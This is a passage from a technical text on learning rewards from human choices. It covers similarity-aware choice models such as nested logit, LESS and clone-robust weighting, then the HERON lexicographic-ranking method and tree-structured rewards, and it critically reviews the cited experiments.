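Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. Several valued the overview and the freedom to choose. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for concentrated, well-trained users and for fewer than 200 clips per round. They warn that careless group judgements add more bad labels than careless pairwise ones. The participant who trained the study's best policy used groups, and described them as "more cognitively demanding" than pairs.

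## Choosing among alternatives that resemble one another

An agent in training repeats itself, so the clips a person sees often include near copies of one behaviour. Models that score each clip separately can then rate that behaviour too low. Correcting this error requires a different model of how people choose.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The assumption behind Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. He proposed in 1959 that each alternative has a positive desirability $v$, and that the chance of choosing it from a set $S$ equals its share of the total:

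$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{v(A)}{\sum_{B \in S} v(B)}$$

With $v = e^{\hat R}$, this is the formula for each choice in a Plackett-Luce ranking. Dividing one probability by another cancels the total, so the odds of A against B do not depend on the rest of the set. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

The best-known objection to Luce's rule is usually illustrated with buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1960 review by the economist Gerard Debreu. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Luce's rule keeps the odds of car against red bus at one to one and gives the blue bus the same odds as the red, so each option gets a third of the trips. Car use falls from a half to a third, even though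 the new bus differs from the old one only in color. More plausibly, the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

### The nested logit model

Transport economists developed the nested logit model in the 1970s to handle such cases. Somebody first sorts the alternatives into groups. The model then treats a choice as having two stages, one between groups and one within the chosen group. For a group $g$ whose members have rewards $R_j$, define

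$$I_g = \log \sum_{j \in g} e^{R_j/\lambda}$$

The probability of choosing member $i$ of group $g$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda I_g}}{\sum_h e^{\lambda I_h}} \times \frac{e^{R_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j \in g} e^{R_j/\lambda}}$$

The within-group parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, grouping has no effect and the model reduces to Luce's rule. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model treats the group as a single alternative that is as good as its best member.

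If a robot has to get around an obstacle, a person might be shown two nearly identical swerves to the left and one to the right, all with a reward of 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the left group has $I = \log 2$ and a weight of $e^{0.5 \log 2} = \sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, against 1 for the right. The person chooses a left swerve with probability $1.41/2.41 \approx 0.59$, split equally between the two.

| $\lambda$ | Each left swerve | Right swerve | False reward gap |
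|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Luce's rule) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column shows what a flat program learns from these choices. At $\lambda = 0.5$, people choose the right swerve 1.41 times as often as either left one, so the program sets its reward $\log 1.41 \approx 0.35$ higher. It would then predict that people shown one swerve of each kind prefer the right one 59% of the time, but they would split evenly. An agent trained on this reward would learn to go right only because the set contained two versions of going left. The error grows with the number of copies, and ten left swerves would produce a false gap of 1.15.

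Full rankings reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If people rank all three swerves, and the same model describes their choice between the last two, the best Plackett-Luce fit still puts the right swerve about 0.22 too high.

### Why pairs alone do not solve it

Pairwise comparisons give the right answer in the swerve example because all three pairs split evenly, but this depends on the swerves being equally good. In nested logit, the log-odds between two members of the same group equal their reward gap divided by $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the log-odds are twice the gap. This may be because a small difference is easy to see between two clips that are otherwise the same.

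Suppose A1 has a value of 1, A2 and B have values of 0, and A1 and A2 form a group. People prefer A1 to A2 with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. They prefer A1 to B with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time, and split evenly between A2 and B. The log-odds around the loop from A1 to A2 to B and back to A1 are $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$, so the cycle condition fails and no set of scores fits these preferences.

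With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A1 a score of 1.31, B a score of 0 and A2 a score of −0.23. The program learns to rank A2 below B, although they are equally good, because A2 lost so often to A1, a very similar option. Even if A2 had a true value of 0.1, it would still score below B.

A program can correct for this if it is given the groups. The comparisons with B place A1 one unit above A2, while the direct comparison places it two units above, and the ratio of the first gap to the second is $\lambda$. This fails if the members of the group are equally good, because both gaps are then zero.

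### Elimination by aspects and preference trees

Unlike nested logit, Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) offers an explanation of why people choose this way. Each alternative has a set of features, or aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with heavier ones more likely, and eliminates every alternative that lacks it. They repeat this until one alternative is left. Aspects that all the remaining alternatives share don't affect the choice, because they eliminate nothing. The order of the aspects varies from one choice to the next, whereas lexicographic comparison uses a fixed order.

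One of Tversky's examples shows how shared aspects affect choices between two options. Someone who has to choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip with an extra dollar will almost always take the dollar. But someone torn between Paris and Rome is still torn if the Paris trip comes with a dollar. The two Paris trips share every aspect except the dollar, so only the dollar affects the choice between them. Bradley-Terry cannot represent both facts because, if Paris and Rome have equal scores, the Paris trip with the dollar must be as likely to be chosen over Rome as over Paris without the dollar.

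A full list of aspects can be enormous, so Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a simpler version in 1979, the preference tree. The alternatives are the tips of the tree, and each branch segment carries the weight of the aspects shared by everything beyond it. A person starts at the root and chooses a branch with probability proportional to its total weight, including the segments beyond it, then does the same at the next fork. In the swerve example, suppose the two left swerves share a weight of 0.59 and have a further 0.41 each, while the right swerve has a weight of 1. The left branch then weighs 1.41 in total, and the choice probabilities are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41, as in nested logit at $\lambda = 0.5$. If only one left swerve is available, its total weight is 1, so it ties with the right swerve.

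The hierarchy in this model of choice describes how the alternatives resemble one another, and the model does not require the agent to have subgoals or options. A tree can group the alternatives in only one way. If a clip of a swerve resembles a second clip in direction and a third in speed, no tree can fully represent both resemblances, but elimination by aspects can.

### Correcting for similar trajectories

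A robot's possible movements make the problem worse, because any path has endless slight variations and some kinds of path have many more than others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapted the choice rule to such paths, or trajectories. Their starting point was a model from economics called the attribute rule, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an alternative that has it. They replaced exact matches between attributes with a continuous measure of similarity:

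$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, and $s$ is highest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases as their features diverge. The denominator measures how crowded the area around $\xi$ is, so trajectories in crowded areas get less weight. If the two left swerves in the earlier example count as identical, each has a crowding of 2 and the right swerve has a crowding of 1, so the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

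Bobu and colleagues tested the formula in an online study where participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw equally long paths to the left and right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Luce's rule, which roboticists call the Boltzmann model, predicts that the left path's share falls to 23%, while LESS predicts that it stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction ($p < 0.05$) but not from the LESS prediction ($p = 0.4$).

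The data are real human choices, and the design isolates the effect of adding similar paths. But only 37 people saw the larger set. The test also treated the 47.5% as exact, though it came from only 40 people, so the evidence against the Boltzmann model is weaker than the p-value suggests. A nested logit with $\lambda$ of about 0.25 would match the 41%, and the sample is too small to distinguish it from full correction.

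Bobu and colleagues then tested how the correction affects reward learning, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. They simulated people who demonstrated paths past two objects, with eight different rewards and 150 random seeds for each. Whether the simulated people followed LESS or the Boltzmann model, inference was more accurate when it assumed the model they followed. The correction therefore helps only if people choose as LESS predicts.

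Because it ignored crowding, the Boltzmann program learned too little from demonstrations in crowded areas, where they had many good alternatives, and too much from demonstrations in sparse areas, where they had few.

Twelve people also guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Their true rewards were unknown, so the researchers could not tell which model found the right reward. They measured consistency instead, checking whether the program reached the same conclusion when it estimated crowding from different random samples of trajectories. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model when learning from one demonstration with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the two did not differ with samples of 300 or more. When the program learned from all twelve demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

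When the set contains only two clips, LESS reduces to Bradley-Terry. Similarity is mutual, so both clips have the same crowding and the correction cancels. LESS therefore does not double the gaps within a group or remove the false gap between A2 and B. It helps with demonstrations and with choices from larger sets, but it cannot explain the extra dollar in Tversky's example.

### Choices from a set that nobody displays

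When someone compares clips, the program knows what was on the screen. With a demonstration it has to guess what else the person might have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that most kinds of feedback are choices of this sort. If $C$ is the set of things the person could have done, and $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that corresponds to choice $c$, then

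$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better choices. A pairwise comparison is the simple case in which $C$ contains two trajectories. Someone who switches a robot off has implicitly chosen between stopping it and letting it carry on, so the program can compare the robot standing still with the rest of its planned path. In the same way, someone who says "Do not go into the water" could have told the robot not to move at all. They didn't, which is evidence that they want it to go somewhere.

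Different kinds of feedback can be combined. Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grid worlds with 50 different true rewards and error-free answers. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. Using both gave a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations alone and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone.

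They also suggest learning from which type of feedback a person chooses. For instance, someone who turns the robot off has chosen not to correct its path. The choice then has two levels, as in nested logit, and the person chooses the type of feedback first. But the formula above still follows Luce's rule at each level, and its denominator depends on a set that the program may have got wrong.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy wrapping caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

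Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret measures how much worse the robot behaved than it would have with the right set, so a negative value means the mistake helped. Each row below covers 24 random cases.

| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret |
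|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one such case, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the least bad. The robot's set contained that path and several better ones, but none of the worse paths the person had rejected. The robot therefore interpreted the demonstration as a deliberate choice of the worst path available, and inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

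The near-zero results in the first two rows follow from a theorem. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the regret therefore averages to zero.

Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming a large set, because this makes the disastrous case less likely. But their sets were mostly random, and they note that real people's oversights are not. Given the findings on similarity, it also matters which paths are added. Adding kinds of path that the person may have considered guards against one error, but adding many slight variants of one path introduces a different error under the Boltzmann rule.

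### Language models and near-identical answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses preference learning to fine-tune language models. Near copies are common among the models' answers, since two answers can say the same thing in different words. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with guesses about a person's favourite pet. If the guesses are "dog" and "cat", and half of people prefer each, adding "feline" should not reduce support for "dog", but under Luce's rule its share falls from a half to a third.

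The researchers also report an experiment with answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. With one answer of each kind per question, a reward model learned correctly that most annotators preferred GPT-4's. With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it gave GPT-3.5's answers the higher scores, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's. Suppose 70% of people want an informative answer and don't mind which. Each of the three informative answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise one gets 30%. Here the reversal happens whenever the majority is below 75%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced when a reward is fitted to pairs, which is the usual method, so their warning applies mainly to larger sets.

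*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that near copies also distort the field's standard method of fitting rewards, and proposes giving less weight to alternatives with many close neighbours. In an experiment with language models as annotators, adding copies to a dataset changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one. Like LESS, the weighting requires a measure of similarity.

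The similarities between alternatives can be learned from people's choices rather than specified in advance. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do this with a correlated probit model, which draws each person's values for all the alternatives from a joint normal distribution. If people who like one alternative tend to like another, the values of the two are positively correlated.

Pairwise comparisons provably cannot reveal the correlations between the values of different alternatives, no matter how many comparisons are collected. If all the alternatives have the same average value, each one in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations. Pairwise comparisons also fail to reveal the correlations when the averages differ. Asking people to choose the best of three alternatives is enough to recover both the averages and the correlations. However, the number of answers has to grow with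 the square of the number of alternatives, because every pair must appear together in enough questions. A set of 240 clips, for example, contains 28,680 pairs.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the correlated model by giving it one person's ranking of four alternatives and having it predict which of two others that person preferred. On simulated data with strong correlations and equal averages, it was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices but 50% when trained on pairs. The flat model, which ignores similarities, also scored 50%. On real people's ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi, the advantage over the flat model nearly disappeared. The largest gain from training on best-of-three choices was about two percentage points, 68% against 66% on one sushi dataset, and the two models tied on most datasets. When trained on pairs, the correlated model did slightly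 worse than the flat model on every real dataset.

Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of alternatives. The flat model's best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna. The correlated model trained on best-of-three choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. This menu included the favourite of more people in the test data.

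Other recent work either keeps IIA or moves away from choice models of this kind. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject every answer but keeps the assumption, calling it tolerable in that setting while noting that correlated alternatives would need a richer model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests whether a trained policy's choice between two answers changes when a third is added. In simulations, a policy trained by the standard method favoured the majority's choice between two answers but switched to the other when a third was added. The proposed alternative, which uses majority preferences instead of a single score, did not switch. Here IIA is a requirement on the trained policy, which could meet it even if the people who trained it do not choose that way.

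### Who supplies the groups, and what if they are wrong

A designer must define the groups in nested logit and the branches in a preference tree, unless there is enough data to infer them. LESS replaces groups with a list of features and a bandwidth, which sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. The program can choose the bandwidth, but a person still has to choose the features. The clusters that Kompatscher and colleagues built for their interface could in principle serve as groups, but they are based on how alike movements look, which may not match what people treat as interchangeable.

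Grouping options wrongly can do as much harm as failing to group them. Suppose the three swerves are distinct and people choose each a third of the time. A program that wrongly groups the left swerves at $\lambda = 0.5$ predicts that, if all three were equally good, each left swerve would be chosen less often than the right one. Because people choose all three equally often, it scores the left swerves 0.35 too high, an error of the same size as before but in the opposite direction. It also underestimates the difference between the left swerves. If people prefer one to the other 73% of the time, the true gap is 1, but the program estimates 0.5.

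Missing features are a likely cause of such mistakes. Two swerves may match in speed, length and distance from the obstacle, but only one passes close to a child. Bobu and colleagues tested a milder problem by simulating people whose sense of similarity depended on two features missing from the program. LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model, but they caution that a missing feature could make all the alternatives seem dissimilar to a person, in which case the Boltzmann model might be better.

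Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model must give the same score to answers it cannot distinguish, so it loses real preferences between them. But finer distinctions expose the model to more cycles in the pooled preferences, which no single score can fit. In their experiments with real preference data, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest error. The cycles in their theory come from disagreement among annotators, not from similarity between answers, so grouping similar answers would not necessarily remove them.

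Researchers can test a grouping by adding a near copy of one alternative to some choice sets but not others, as Bobu and colleagues did with their extra paths. If the groups are right, the copy should take most of its share from the alternative it resembles. If it takes from all the alternatives in proportion to their shares, Luce's rule is adequate without the groups.

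## Criteria ranked by importance

Bukharin and colleagues propose HERON, a method in which a person ranks the feedback signals once instead of comparing hundreds of pairs of clips. This is faster when the person already knows their priorities. Someone judging traffic at a road junction, for example, may care most about short queues, then short waits, then everything else.

### How HERON labels a pair

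The expert chooses the signals and puts them in order of importance, $z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_n$, with each one written so that higher is better. Queue length therefore enters with a minus sign. The program collects segments from the agent's current policy and adds up each signal over the steps of each segment. It then compares two segments on the most important signal:

$$
\text{label} =
\begin{cases}
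\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 & \text{if } z_1(\sigma^1) > z_1(\sigma^2) + \delta_1 \\
\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1 & \text{if } z_1(\sigma^2) > z_1(\sigma^1) + \delta_1 \\
\text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

If the two segments are within the margin $\delta_1$ of each other, the program runs the same test on $z_2$ with its own margin $\delta_2$, and so on down the list. It discards any pair that no signal separates. It then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the remaining labels and trains the agent on it, as in flat preference learning. If the starting policy is poor, the program repeats the process with segments from the improved policy, because a reward fitted to random behaviour becomes much less accurate once the agent behaves differently.

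Suppose the margins are 10 cars for queue length and 30 seconds for waiting time. One segment has a queue of 42 cars and an average wait of 50 seconds, and the other has 47 cars and 95 seconds. The queues differ by 5 cars, which is within the margin, so the program compares waiting times and ranks the first segment higher. If the second segment had a queue of 30 cars, it would rank higher no matter how long its drivers waited.

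Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to one standard deviation of its signal. If the signals are independent and normally distributed, two random segments differ by less than the margin on a given signal 52% of the time, so queue length would decide about half of the pairs, waiting time a quarter and the next signal an eighth. In the traffic data, each level decided a fairly similar share, so the real signals evidently didn't fit these assumptions. A yes-or-no signal can never produce a near tie under this rule, because its standard deviation is at most 0.5 and two unequal values always differ by 1.

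In this scheme, the expert chooses which signals to measure and ranks them by importance, but never judges any behaviour. Six signals have 720 possible orders, so a full ranking holds at most 9.5 bits, about as much as ten answers in flat preference learning. Choosing the signals probably matters more than ranking them. Once the expert has done both, the number of labelled pairs depends only on computing time, so it doesn't measure how much human effort the method needs.

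The labels also don't show how strong a preference is. A large win on queue length and a narrow win on the least important signal each count as one preference. Bukharin and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from higher levels, but leave this for later work.

### How margins create cycles

Lexicographic comparison always produces a consistent ordering, as in a dictionary, but adding margins can make the ordering inconsistent. This can happen with just three segments, with a margin of 1 on the more important signal and 0.5 on the other.

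| Segment | More important signal | Less important signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

A and B differ by only 0.6 on the more important signal, which is within the margin, so the other signal determines the preference and B beats A. C beats B for the same reason. But the two small differences add up to 1.2 between A and C, which exceeds the margin, so A beats C.

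The cycle condition fails here in the strongest way, since no ordering of the three segments agrees with all three labels. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, although the labelling program always picks the same segment from a given pair.

Such cycles can be rare. With two independent, bell-shaped signals and margins of one standard deviation, about 0.3% of random triples form a cycle. Correlation between the signals changes this rate, and adding signals creates more ways for a cycle to form. At 0.3%, the effect on the fitted reward would be small, but it would fall on the segments where the criteria conflict, which are the cases a ranking is meant to resolve.

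Setting the margins to zero removes the cycles but also most of the hierarchy, because two segments rarely have exactly the same value on a continuous signal, so the most important signal would decide almost every pair. Bukharin and colleagues report that margins from zero to two standard deviations worked well. This makes a margin easier to choose, but it could also mean that the lower-ranked signals contributed little in that test.

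### What a ranking adds to a weighted sum

The usual alternative to HERON is a weighted sum of the signals, with weights chosen by hand. With suitable weights, this sum can also rank responses lexicographically. Suppose annotators rate a response from 0 to 4 on five criteria, which have weights of 625, 125, 25, 5 and 1 in order of importance. One extra point on the top criterion adds 625, while full marks on the other four add at most $4 \times (125+25+5+1) = 624$. The weighted sum therefore puts every possible set of ratings in lexicographic order, just as the first differing digit determines which of two equally long numbers is larger.

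This works for any finite set of values, but not for continuous signals, because even a tiny advantage on the top signal must outweigh any advantage on the next one, and no finite weight can guarantee that. Debreu proved in 1954 that no single-number score can represent a lexicographic ordering of two continuous quantities. HERON's final reward is a single number, so it can only approximate such an ordering.

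A ranking also constrains an agent less when the agent maximises expected reward. Under the weights above, suppose an action is certain to gain one point on the least important criterion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point on the most important. The expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 0.625, so the agent takes the gamble. Someone who always put the top criterion first would refuse. HERON's agent also maximises the expected value of its fitted reward, so it can make the same kind of trade.

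If a weighted sum can produce the same order, HERON's advantage must come from something else. One possible advantage is convenience, since an expert can rank queue length above waiting time without deciding how many seconds of waiting one car is worth. Another is that the labels don't depend on a signal's scale. Doubling every value of a signal, along with its margin, changes none of the labels, but in a weighted sum it doubles that signal's influence. A third is the margins, which let a lower-ranked signal matter when the difference above it is trivial. Finally, the fitted network spreads the reward over individual states and actions, which may give the agent more guidance during training than the raw signals do. The margins and the choice of order concern what the expert prefers, while the other possible advantages concern how easily a designer can build a reward and an agent can learn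 from it.

### The experiments

#### Traffic lights

Bukharin and colleagues simulated four junctions in a two-by-two grid, with one agent per junction and 700 cars an hour entering on each incoming lane. The six signals were queue length, waiting time, delay, emergency stops, light changes and cars that got through. They scored every agent with a weighted sum of these six signals, taken from earlier traffic research.

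The main baseline was a weighted sum whose weights shrank by a constant factor from one signal to the next. It used the same ranking as HERON, and the researchers tried ten values of the factor, so the comparison was reasonably fair. HERON scored higher than this baseline, and higher than combinations of agents trained on one signal each ($p < 0.005$). The paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

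HERON's agents also beat agents trained directly on the evaluation reward, probably because HERON's reward was easier to learn from. That would matter a great deal here, as training lasted only three episodes of 3,000 steps. HERON's reward cannot have captured the goal better, because the evaluation reward defined the goal.

The researchers always ranked the number of cars getting through first and varied whether queue length, waiting time or delay came second. As expected, the agents improved on whichever measure was ranked second. Rankings that placed waiting time low gave unstable results, because an agent can keep traffic moving while leaving a few cars stuck for a long time.

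To test robustness, the researchers changed the speed limit halfway through training, from 35 miles an hour to between 25 and 45. HERON still reached a high reward. Training with the weighted sum was sensitive to the change at its best learning rate, and slow at a rate low enough to keep it stable.

The researchers also compared tuning effort. An automatic search over weights, without the ranking, trained good agents but took 5 to 15 times as many attempts as HERON. A weighted sum could therefore work well, but the ranking led to a good reward in fewer attempts. Training with HERON took about 25% longer than training with a weighted sum.

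#### Code

For programming problems, HERON ranked the percentage of tests passed, the type of error, and the similarity of the program's structure to an expert solution. It was compared with two hand-written rewards from earlier work. The first, CodeRL, gives −1 to a program that fails to compile, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. The second, based on PPOCoder, adds a bonus for structural similarity. All the methods trained the same code model, which is small by current standards. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 test problems for which at least one of $K$ attempts was correct.

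| Reward | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | 1.23 | 3.08 | 5.50 | 7.62 |
| CodeRL | 1.71 | 4.12 | 7.26 | 9.81 |
| HERON | 1.72 | 4.19 | 7.49 | 10.19 |

With one attempt, HERON and CodeRL are practically tied. The gap grows to 0.38 points at 50 attempts, and the paper reports significance only for the larger numbers of attempts ($p < 0.05$). Bukharin and colleagues suggest that HERON encourages more varied programs because its learned reward can give credit to a promising program that fails a test. Without further training, HERON solved 7.40% of a separate set of 974 simpler problems at the first attempt, and CodeRL solved 6.58%.

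In this experiment, the researchers also multiplied HERON's learned reward by $\alpha^F$, where $F$ was 3 for a program that passed every test, 2 for one that failed a test and 1 for one that produced an error. They tried $\alpha$ at 1, 2 and 3. At 3, the multipliers are 27, 9 and 3. This scaling puts hand-chosen numbers back into a method designed to avoid them, and the results do not show how much of the small gain came from the ranking alone.

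#### Language models

The language-model test used responses that annotators had rated from 0 to 4 on five criteria. HERON ranked the criteria in the order correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used the resulting preferences to train Phi-2, a small language model. Two baselines used weighted sums of the same ratings, one with equal weights and the other with decreasing weights. Four automatic judges compared each trained model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. HERON's model won 64.6% of these comparisons on average, against 57.1% for decreasing weights and 56.1% for equal weights, and had the highest win rate with every judge.

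These ratings use the same 0-to-4 scale as the earlier example. If a rating's standard deviation is below 1, a one-point difference exceeds the margin. If this is true for all five criteria, HERON's preferences are exactly those given by the 625-to-1 weights. The decreasing-weights baseline would also have given this order if it had been applied to the raw ratings and each weight had been at most a fifth of the one before. The paper doesn't state how quickly its weights decreased.

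The training algorithms differed as well. HERON used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model. The baselines used REINFORCE, which makes a response more likely in proportion to its reward. The seven-point gap could therefore come from the algorithm, the hierarchy or both. Training a baseline with DPO on pairs ranked by the weighted sums would have isolated the effect of the hierarchy.

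#### Simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues also tried four robotics tasks in which the signals have no obvious order. The scores below come from the true reward, whose highest possible value is close to 1.

| Training reward | Ant | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

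HERON did clearly better than the weighted sum on Ant. The differences on Half-Cheetah and Pendulum were only 0.01, and on Half-Cheetah both methods fell far short of the true reward. The true reward in these tasks is itself a weighted sum of signals, so weighted sums are suitable here, and the baseline failed because its steadily shrinking weights were wrong.

#### No test against human comparisons

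The paper comes closest to testing HERON against flat preference learning on the pendulum task, where a simulated labeller compared trajectories by their true reward. The researchers varied the number of labels, and HERON matched the result of learning from them, although they caution that it would not do so in every environment. They argue that weighted sums are the right baseline because HERON is meant for cases where human comparisons are too expensive. They also say that people can give a reward model more informative feedback than HERON's signals can.

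This defence of the design is reasonable, but it leaves open whether ranking criteria is a better use of a person's time than comparing clips. A direct test would be to have one group spend an hour choosing and ranking signals and another spend an hour comparing clips, then have both groups judge the trained agents. The test would also have to include the work of building the sensors or tests that produce the signals. Comparing clips also lets a person reject one because a robot looks dangerous, even if nobody thought to measure danger.

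### Whether people decide this way

Bukharin and colleagues say that their procedure resembles human decision-making, in which people consider the most important factor first and then lesser ones. They offer no evidence for this, but psychologists have studied the rule for decades under the name "lexicographic semiorder". Its best-known test is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969).

Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7-in-24 chance of winning \$5.00, and each later gamble offered 25 cents less and one more chance in 24, ending with an 11-in-24 chance of \$4.00. He showed the chances as slices of a circle, which made neighbouring gambles look nearly the same. Someone who cares most about the chance of winning, but ignores small differences in it, will choose the larger prize between neighbours and the better chance between the two extremes. This produces a cycle like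 the one in the table of segments A, B and C. Most of Tversky's participants showed this pattern across repeated choices, but he had only eight, chosen from a group of eighteen because a preliminary session suggested they might show it.

Later work makes the pattern look like an exception. Michael Birnbaum tested lexicographic semiorders in a series of experiments and set out three further tests in a 2010 paper, *Testing Lexicographic Semiorders as Models of Decision Making*. In HERON's terms, one test is whether a large enough difference in waiting time can overturn a decision based on queue length. Under the lexicographic rule, it can't if the queues differ by more than the margin. Another is whether two differences, each too small to change a choice alone, can change it together. Under the rule they can't, because signals are compared one at a time. The third test changes something that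 both alternatives share, which should make no difference if people consider only how the alternatives differ.

Birnbaum found systematic violations in all three tests. Most people combined the attributes, and few gave answers that fitted any version of the lexicographic rule. Very few showed the cycles the rule predicts. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that much of the apparent intransitivity in such experiments, including Tversky's, fits people whose preferences are consistent at any moment but vary between occasions.

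These are choices between gambles, and people may judge robot videos or traffic reports differently. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, found that people under time pressure considered less information and compared alternatives one attribute at a time. A tired annotator might therefore follow HERON's rule more closely than a careful one would, but that is a poor reason to build the rule into a reward.

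HERON can still be useful even if it doesn't describe human choice accurately, since an expert may endorse a strict priority as a policy, as safety rules often do. In that case the ranking is a standard for what the agent should do, and its labels should not be treated as predictions of what people would say. The labels are most likely to depart from people's judgements when two options differ by just over the margin on one signal and by an enormous amount in the opposite direction on the next.

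### Reward trees learned from comparisons

HERON's ranking is easy to read, but the neural network fitted to its labels is not. Other methods use the usual comparisons of whole behaviours, made by people or programs, to learn a reward that can be drawn as a diagram. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) represents the reward as a decision tree. Each fork tests whether one measured quantity, such as a car's distance from its goal, is below a threshold, and each final branch, or leaf, assigns a fixed reward. The hierarchy is a sequence of tests on a single moment of behaviour, and it need not match anyone's order of importance.

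#### Growing a tree

A tree's output does not change smoothly with its thresholds, so gradient descent cannot fit the tree directly. Bewley and Lecue instead start by giving each trajectory a score, choosing scores that fit the comparisons under a model similar to Bradley-Terry but based on the normal curve. They then divide each score equally among the trajectory's steps, and set the reward of a leaf to the average share of all the steps that land in it.

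Suppose two ten-step trajectories have overall scores of 10 and 0, so each step is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The good trajectory spends eight steps near the goal and two far away, and the bad one does the opposite. The leaf for "near" then has a reward of $(8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0)/10 = 0.8$, and the leaf for "far" has 0.2. The trajectories' total rewards are 6.8 and 3.2, which are in the right order but closer together than the original scores.

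The program grows the tree by trying every available threshold on every quantity and making the split that leaves the steps within each leaf most alike in value. It repeats this up to a size limit. It then merges leaves one at a time and keeps the version that best balances explaining the comparisons with having few leaves.

Equal sharing gives credit to anything that usually accompanies success, whether or not it contributed. Bewley and Lecue saw this when 62 people compared recorded behaviour on four tasks. With the pooled feedback, agents learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum nearly as well as with simulated labels, but they failed at the other two tasks. In a maze, most recorded trajectories that reached the top third went on to the food, so the tree rewarded the whole top third and the agent stopped short of the food. In a driving task, the car always started facing right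 and successful runs tended to have the goal straight ahead, so the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor even when the goal was outside it.

Before seeing these results, the participants ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the two they found hardest were the two that failed. Using the same recordings, the simulated labeller succeeded on the driving task and came close on the maze. So the quality of the human answers probably contributed to the failures, along with the biased recordings.

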